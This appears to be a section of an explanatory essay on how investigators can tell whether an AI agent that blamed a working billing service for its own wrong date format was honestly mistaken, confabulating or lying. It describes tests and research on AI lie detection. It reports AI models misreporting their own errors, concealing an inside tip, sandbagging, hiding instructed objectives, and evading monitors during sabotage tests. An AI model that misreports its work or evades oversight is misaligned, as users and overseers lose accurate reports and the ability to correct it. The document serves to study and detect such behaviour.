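None of these analyses examines an agent that blamed a working tool for its own error. Researchers could apply the same methods to the March invoice, with the rejected date and the full error message in the agent's context. If the agent reported an outage, an attribution graph might show whether a common explanation for failed calls had outweighed the error message, or whether the agent had used the message to work out what to hide.

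## Tests that would tell the three apart

Few operators can trace a model's internal activity, but many can save an agent's session and rerun parts of it. That is enough for six tests on the March invoice case. The agent sent "03/2026" to a tool that accepts only "2026-03", then told the user that the billing service was down. A replay and the uptime record have shown that the service was running, and the investigator now wants to know why the agent blamed it.

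### Six tests on the March invoice

Each test should start from its own copy of the session, because anything the investigator asks or reveals stays in the context and can affect later answers. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked the model one follow-up question after a suspected lie, recorded the answer, and reset the conversation to that point before asking the next.

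| Test | Honest misdiagnosis predicts | Confabulated excuse predicts | Strategic misreport predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check what the agent had read | The error message was missing, vague or easy to misread | The message was missing, or the agent made no use of it | The context contained the true cause |
| Resample the explanation | Almost always an outage | An outage, an expired login, a timeout | Mostly an outage, or always some outside cause |
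| Ask neutrally in a copy of the session | An outage | Changing answers, or "I don't know" | The wrong date |
| Remove the penalty for failure | No change | Little change | Less blame on the service |
| Offer a cheap check of the service | The agent runs it and withdraws the blame | The agent may skip it, but accepts the result if it looks | The agent skips it, or leaves out the result |
| Present the log | The agent corrects the cause and its next call | The agent agrees, perhaps with a new story | The agent concedes only what the log shows |

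Checking what the agent had read can rule out a strategic misreport but can't establish one. The investigator reconstructs the agent's context when it made the report, including any compaction summary and the tool's description, which might state the date format. If nothing in the context pointed to the date, the agent had almost certainly not identified it as the cause. If the context included the error message, all three kinds of false blame remain possible, since a model can read a result and still misreport it, as Opus 4.6 did with 492.

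The investigator can resample the explanation by generating perhaps 50 reports from the point just before the original one. If the agent blames the date in 45 of them and an outage in five, the original report was an unlucky draw, and there is little reason to look for a motive. If it blames an outage in all 50, it may believe there was one, may be hiding the date, or may blame outages out of habit. The investigator can test for the habit by replacing the error message with one about a full disk. An agent with no mistake of its own to hide should report the full disk, whereas one that blames outages out of habit would still blame an outage.

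The quick check could be a command that reports in one call whether the service is running. An agent that skips it may be avoiding the answer or just careless. The investigator can distinguish the two by offering the same command in a session where another program made the failing call. A careless agent should be about equally likely to skip the command in either session.

Showing the agent the log is the least informative test, because agents often agree with whoever corrects them. The test needs a control session in which the service really was down and the date was right, but the investigator shows the agent a log altered to list the date as the cause of the failure. If the agent confesses there too, its confession in the real session is weak evidence. Correcting the date in its next call would be better evidence than an apology, though the agent might do that only because it was corrected.

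### Asking with and without pressure

The MASK benchmark is the best-developed precedent for the neutral question. Ren and colleagues built it from about 1,500 examples, each based on a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to misstate the answer, for instance by having it write for someone who would gain from the falsehood. Separate prompts then ask about the same proposition without the pressure.

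In MASK, the model answers the neutral question three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two indirect questions about related details. Another language model converts each answer into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. Examples where the neutral answers disagree go into the "no belief" category, which is the closest MASK category to a confabulated excuse.

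Ten prominent models from 2024 and early 2025 lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A billing agent built on a more capable model should therefore know more about date formats, but these results are no reason to expect it to be more honest. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the rates are out of date.

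Ren and colleagues checked their labels in two ways. Human labels for 150 examples agreed with those from the automated procedure in 86.4% of cases. The researchers also asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true, in a follow-up meant to take it out of its assigned role. Excluding evasive answers, its self-reports matched the labels in 83.6% of cases.

A mismatch between the two answers may still come from play-acting. In one MASK prompt that Smith and colleagues examine, the model plays an agent who guards a secret facility under the White House and must tell the President whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its upright posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. Most of the models they asked judged most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When they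 asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

The billing session is useful here because nobody wrote it as a test, and the recording already includes whatever pressure the agent was under. The investigator has to add only a neutral version, perhaps by telling the agent in a copy of the session that its answer will go into a maintenance file and will not affect its rating.

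### Beliefs about one session

MASK tests models on facts they can recall in any conversation, but the cause of one failed call exists only in that session. A fresh copy of the model has no belief about the March invoice. An investigator could ask it which format the tool requires, but a correct answer would show only that the model can recall the format. At the end of a long job, the agent might also be able to recall the format but fail to connect it with the failure.

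The investigator therefore has to ask the neutral question of a copy of the agent that has the original context. Indirect questions can also be about the session. For example, the investigator might ask whether the same call would work in an hour, or have the agent write the call it would try next. An agent that believes there was an outage should answer yes to the first and use "03/2026" again in the second.

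Pacchiardi and colleagues came close to this design with invented facts about fictional characters. They put each fact in the prompt and treated any answer that contradicted it as an unambiguous lie. That label is more reliable for a short prompt than for a working session with hundreds of tool results, where an agent can overlook information it was given.

The copy should branch off before the agent blames the service, because a copy that already contains the false report may repeat it for consistency, or may read it as established fact and believe it. In the same study, GPT-3.5 stood by its lies in more than 80% of follow-up questions without being told to.

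Even a well-placed question can create the belief it seems to reveal. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, demonstrated this with a guessing game on two publicly downloadable models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He told each model to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE", then later asked for its choice. The text before that question was identical in every run, so the model's state was identical too, and no run could have contained its own choice. The models still named an option, and their answers were spread over all ten.

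When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models assigned it about 99.9% of their answer probability, so they could report a choice that existed. Without one, they produced an answer when asked. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of reading such an answer as an earlier decision. Similarly, once a choice was in the text, the models gave reasons that fitted it.

In the billing session, the context contained the rejected date and the error message, but it may not have contained the conclusion that the date had caused the error. A neutral "What went wrong?" could prompt the agent to reread the message and work out the cause for the first time. Its answer would then show only that it could have known the cause when it blamed the service, not that it did. Shkolnikov makes this objection to the logic-puzzle study by Wu, Du and colleagues, which used answers to simpler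 questions as evidence of what a model had believed earlier.

The agent's actions before the question are better evidence, because the investigator can't have caused them. If the agent fetched the April invoice with "2026-04" after the March request failed, but before it reported an outage for March, it was already using the right format. It may still have changed the format without linking the old one to the failure. If it had also written "fix date" in its task list, there would be little doubt about what it believed.

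### From a misleading sentence to a motive

Knowing what the agent believed doesn't establish why it said something else. Shkolnikov breaks the inference into steps. A misleading output doesn't show that the model preferred that output. Even if the model did prefer it, the preference may have had nothing to do with how useful the output was for misleading someone. And if the preference did depend on that usefulness, we still wouldn't know where the strategy came from.

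A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software running it often picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, so it can pick an answer that the model rated lower. Shkolnikov gave the models an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether it recorded more than five. In states where the sampling settings left the false answer possible, about one in five sampled answers was false. The settings left it possible in only 123 of 480 states for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. For a commercial model with hidden probabilities, sampling the answer many times gives an estimate of which answer the model rates higher.

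To test whether the usefulness of a false answer mattered, he adapted a well-known scenario in which a trading agent called Alpha buys shares on an inside tip and then reports to its manager, Amy. In one version Amy didn't know what prompted the trade, and in the other she had already seen the tip. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. A false answer could mislead Amy only if she hadn't seen the tip, so this is good evidence that the chance to mislead her affected what the models preferred to say.

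The size of the effect depended heavily on the wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen under positively framed questions, but 8 and 1 under negatively framed ones. The test therefore needs to ask the billing agent both whether the service had been working and whether it had been down, because the two questions might produce very different results.

Another test of the same kind removes the penalty for failure. In one copy of the session, the operator's instructions would say that the agent's errors lower its rating, and in another that nobody will rate this job. If the agent blames the service in 80% of resampled reports under the first instruction and 30% under the second, the penalty explains much of the blame. But payoffs were the one factor Shkolnikov could not settle, because checks on whether the models had correctly represented the gains and losses fell below his standard.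 Varying what the user already knows has firmer support. The investigator could tell the agent in one copy that the user is looking at the log, and in another that the user can't open it.

Varying what the user knows would also help to identify a habit, which shouldn't depend on that knowledge. An agent that drops the claim only when the user can see the log is responding to what the user knows, as it would have to if the claim were a tactic. But it might also have learned two habits, one for each kind of prompt, and an investigator would need to test several new variations to make that explanation unlikely.

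In his last step, Shkolnikov examined where the strategy came from. He gave the models a reason to conceal the tip, and in another condition he also told them how to do it, by describing the trade as the result of public analysis. Supplying this tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The models were therefore much less inclined to conceal the tip when they had only a motive and an opportunity, although any concealment without an explicit tactic could still have come from training.

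He concludes that none of these experiments shows a deceptive objective that belongs to the model itself, and he knows of no other experiment that does. This matters less for false blame than it might seem, because a misreport can be strategic wherever the agent learned the strategy. The source does determine the remedy, because the operator is responsible for deleting an instruction never to admit faults, and the developer for removing a tactic learned in training. One independent researcher ran the experiments, using two fairly small models and a fictional trader, so the percentages should not be applied to billing agents.

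### Making the model more willing to tell

An investigator could try to make the model more honest and then ask it directly, instead of inferring the truth from a pattern of answers. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in five settings where Claude models say false things. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 picks wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user states a harmful purpose, but picks the right ones otherwise. In another, the researchers trained the model to obey a coded instruction and deny that there was one.

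The best method tested was fine-tuning, which is training a finished model a little further on new examples. These examples paired prompts that encouraged deception with honest replies, and were unrelated to the five settings. Fine-tuning raised average honesty from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. More elaborate methods, such as adjusting the model's internal activity, did worse.

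They also tried to detect lies by asking a model whether a transcript contained falsehoods. The score was AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest statement, where 0.5 is guessing. The untreated model scored 0.82 when it judged its own statements, and an honesty-trained version scored 0.88.

To apply the method to the invoice, a tester would give the saved session to an honesty-trained copy of the agent and ask why the call failed. The training examples contain nothing about billing, so a correct answer must come from the session or from what the model already knew. That answer would show that the original agent had enough information to name the date. But as with the neutral question, the copy might work out the cause only when asked.

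The method is also weakest where investigators most need it. The best combination reached or came close to 80% honesty in three settings, but made the least progress with a model trained to pursue a hidden goal. That model answered honestly 36% of the time with honesty training and 10% with prompting alone. Wang and colleagues aren't sure how well it knew its own goal. It would be similarly unclear how well a billing agent knew its own motive, so an honesty-trained copy may be better at naming the cause of the failure than at explaining why the agent hid it.

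Anthropic had Opus 4.6 write the user's next message after the 492 report, but without a comparison case. Wang and colleagues included one in a similar check, using a model trained to do badly at maths unless the prompt contained a password. The written continuation admitted an error after 77% of wrong solutions and 40% of correct ones, so an admission raises the odds of a real error by a factor of only about 1.9.

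Trained confessions go a step further by teaching a model to report on itself. OpenAI used a form of this when it rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that a task was impossible. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In each, the model answered a school-level question correctly or incorrectly, then said truthfully whether its answer was correct.

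The researchers then gave the model tasks of 20 to 150 turns with an instruction it was told to keep secret, such as always booking a particular airline. Under direct questioning, the untrained model always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of confessions that were true, was 0.98, compared with 0 for the untrained model. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

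The researchers also gave the model an innocent cover story to use if it came under suspicion. In three of the four tasks, this did not change how much of the real objective was revealed. The result is encouraging because a cover story is much like a false excuse.

However, the secret was a sentence in the model's prompt, which it could read while answering. The model admitted having the instruction whether or not it had managed to carry it out. A billing agent that learned in training to protect its ratings would have no such sentence to read. It would have to report a tendency, which Li and colleagues didn't test. Confession training also left the model just as likely to complete its hidden objectives. A fair test for false blame would be to train an agent to admit errors of fact, then question it both after sessions in which it had sent a wrong date and after sessions in which the service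 had failed.

### How far to trust the chain of thought

In variant C, the chain-of-thought note about the date format is good evidence that the agent had identified the true cause. If the agent goes on to write there that an outage will sound better, that is the most direct evidence of motive an investigator is likely to find, provided the text is the raw reasoning and not a summary.

A chain of thought without such a note is much harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues accept written reasoning as a sound source of labels for current models, because those models struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing out the steps. But this method labels every unwritten deception as honest, and a more capable model may need to write less. False blame also needs few steps, since replacing "I sent the wrong date" with "the service is down" takes less planning than almost any other deception.

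OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on September 3, suggests that the chain of thought is becoming less reliable. Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it deliberately did badly on tests without being caught and sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

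These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. False blame needs hardly any, so it would remain a risk. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. When an agent is built on such a model, investigators should give very little weight to an innocent-looking chain of thought, but still give considerable weight to an incriminating one.

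### A worked calculation

No single test can tell the three apart, so an investigator has to combine them. The calculation below uses invented numbers for a case in which the error message was in the agent's context, but only as a terse code that the agent could have misread. The first row gives the probability, before testing, that the false blame was a lie, a confabulation or an honest mistake. Each row for a test result gives the probability of that result for each kind of blame.

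| | Honest misdiagnosis | Confabulated excuse | Strategic misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| The explanation is stable | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Blame falls when the penalty goes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| **Probability after two tests** | **42%** | **8%** | **50%** |
| A neutral answer names the date | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| New product | 0.0020 | 0.0024 | 0.0384 |
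| **Probability after three tests** | **5%** | **6%** | **90%** |

Each probability is the product of the numbers in its column divided by the sum of the three products. For an honest misdiagnosis, the product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.040, and 0.040 / 0.096 is about 42%. The final percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.

After two tests, an honest misdiagnosis is nearly as likely as a strategic misreport. The stable explanation is strong evidence against confabulation but barely helps distinguish the other two. The neutral answer does distinguish them, because an agent that sincerely believes there was an outage should rarely blame the date when asked.

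The result therefore depends heavily on the 0.05 figure. If the neutral question prompts half of all sincerely mistaken agents to reread the error code and work out the cause, the figure becomes 0.5 and the final probabilities change to 33%, 4% and 63%. Deferred commitment can therefore make a fairly confident accusation uncertain.

The starting probabilities matter as much. If the starting probability of a strategic misreport were 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the other two kinds kept the same proportions to each other, all three results together would raise it to only 44%. Nobody has measured how common each kind of false blame is among agents in use.

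Multiplying the numbers also assumes that the tests are independent within each kind of blame, so that one result doesn't make another more likely. This is doubtful here because an agent with a fixed habit of blaming outages would give a stable explanation and also ignore the penalty, so the two results would partly measure the same thing. The table also has no column for such a habit, and its probabilities add up to 100% even if none of its three explanations is correct.

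### Where would the likelihoods come from?

To replace the invented numbers with measured ones, researchers would need many sessions in which they knew whether the agent had made an honest mistake, confabulated or lied. Smith and colleagues argue that reliably labelled examples of strategic deception don't yet exist. If we know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often infer the third. For example, we can usually work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we can assume that it wants food or safety. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, so many combinations of the two could explain a false statement.

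Changing the prompt to find out what an agent believes can also change the belief. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, ordinary questioning rarely got it to take back the claim, and they think it may have adopted the identity. But after a MASK prompt, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always got it to take back what it had said. Similarly, a billing agent told that "nobody will rate this job" might reconsider what caused the failure, or it might just start playing a different role.

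One response is to build models whose beliefs researchers can verify. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes 13 "model organisms" built at the UK AI Security Institute, which are models trained to behave in a certain way so that researchers can study the behaviour. Some assume that the user is a woman but deny assuming this when asked. Given a sentence to translate into French, such a model writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending, and its chain of thought gives the user's sex as the reason. The model acts on one belief and states another, as a billing agent would if it corrected the date and blamed the service.

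The researchers then tested detectors on these models, including probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. When ordinary versions of the same models were prompted to lie, the detectors' median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained models, the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, while a judge that does read it scored 0.82.

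That success is partly due to the test's design, because the researchers had verified the organisms' beliefs by reading their chains of thought, which gives an advantage to a judge that also reads them. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so they can only build liars that some method can catch. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a later probe study, compares its results with theirs on seven of the organisms, and the lies in that comparison are again the ones that a chain-of-thought monitor flagged.

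Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but could still be useful as one tool among several. They also give a reason to check published accuracy figures. When they repeated an earlier probe study and corrected an error in how its code set the threshold, the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%.

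The objection is weaker against false blame than against deception in general, for two reasons. First, Smith and colleagues themselves suggest that agents may be better subjects than chatbots, because agents take actions that can contradict their words. Second, investigators can control and repeat the cause of a rejected date, which partly answers their warning that behaviour outside the laboratory has more possible explanations.

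Researchers can also produce confabulations and honest mistakes deliberately by withholding the true cause from the agent. They can have the tool return only "request failed" and leave the date format out of its description, or they can delete the error message from the context before asking what happened. An agent that then blames an outage can't be strategically misreporting the date problem, because it has no information about it. Researchers would still have to check whether each explanation is stable to tell the two kinds apart. Running the six tests on many such sessions would show how often each test wrongly points to a lie.

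Researchers would not know what share of real strategic misreports each test catches, since they can only instruct or train agents to produce them. But even a rough lower estimate would be useful if false alarms were rare. If blame fell after a penalty was removed in 2% of the manufactured sessions and in only 20% of strategic misreports, a drop would still raise the odds of a strategic misreport tenfold. This would hold only if the manufactured sessions closely resembled the real one. They lack the error message that a lying agent would have read, so researchers would also need sessions in which the message is present but very hard to interpret.

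Some reports will not fit one category. An agent may half suspect the date, have some reason to suspect the service, and mention the service because that is less embarrassing. Another may confabulate an outage, then later read its own report, believe it and act on it. A third may make an innocent slip and defend it after noticing. When the kind of blame changes over time, the investigator can classify each statement separately. When two causes operate at once, the tests can sometimes measure how much each contributes. If removing the penalty lowers the rate of blame from 80% to 50%, the penalty accounts for 30 percentage points. The investigator still has to explain the other 50 by a mistake, a gap in the record or a habit.
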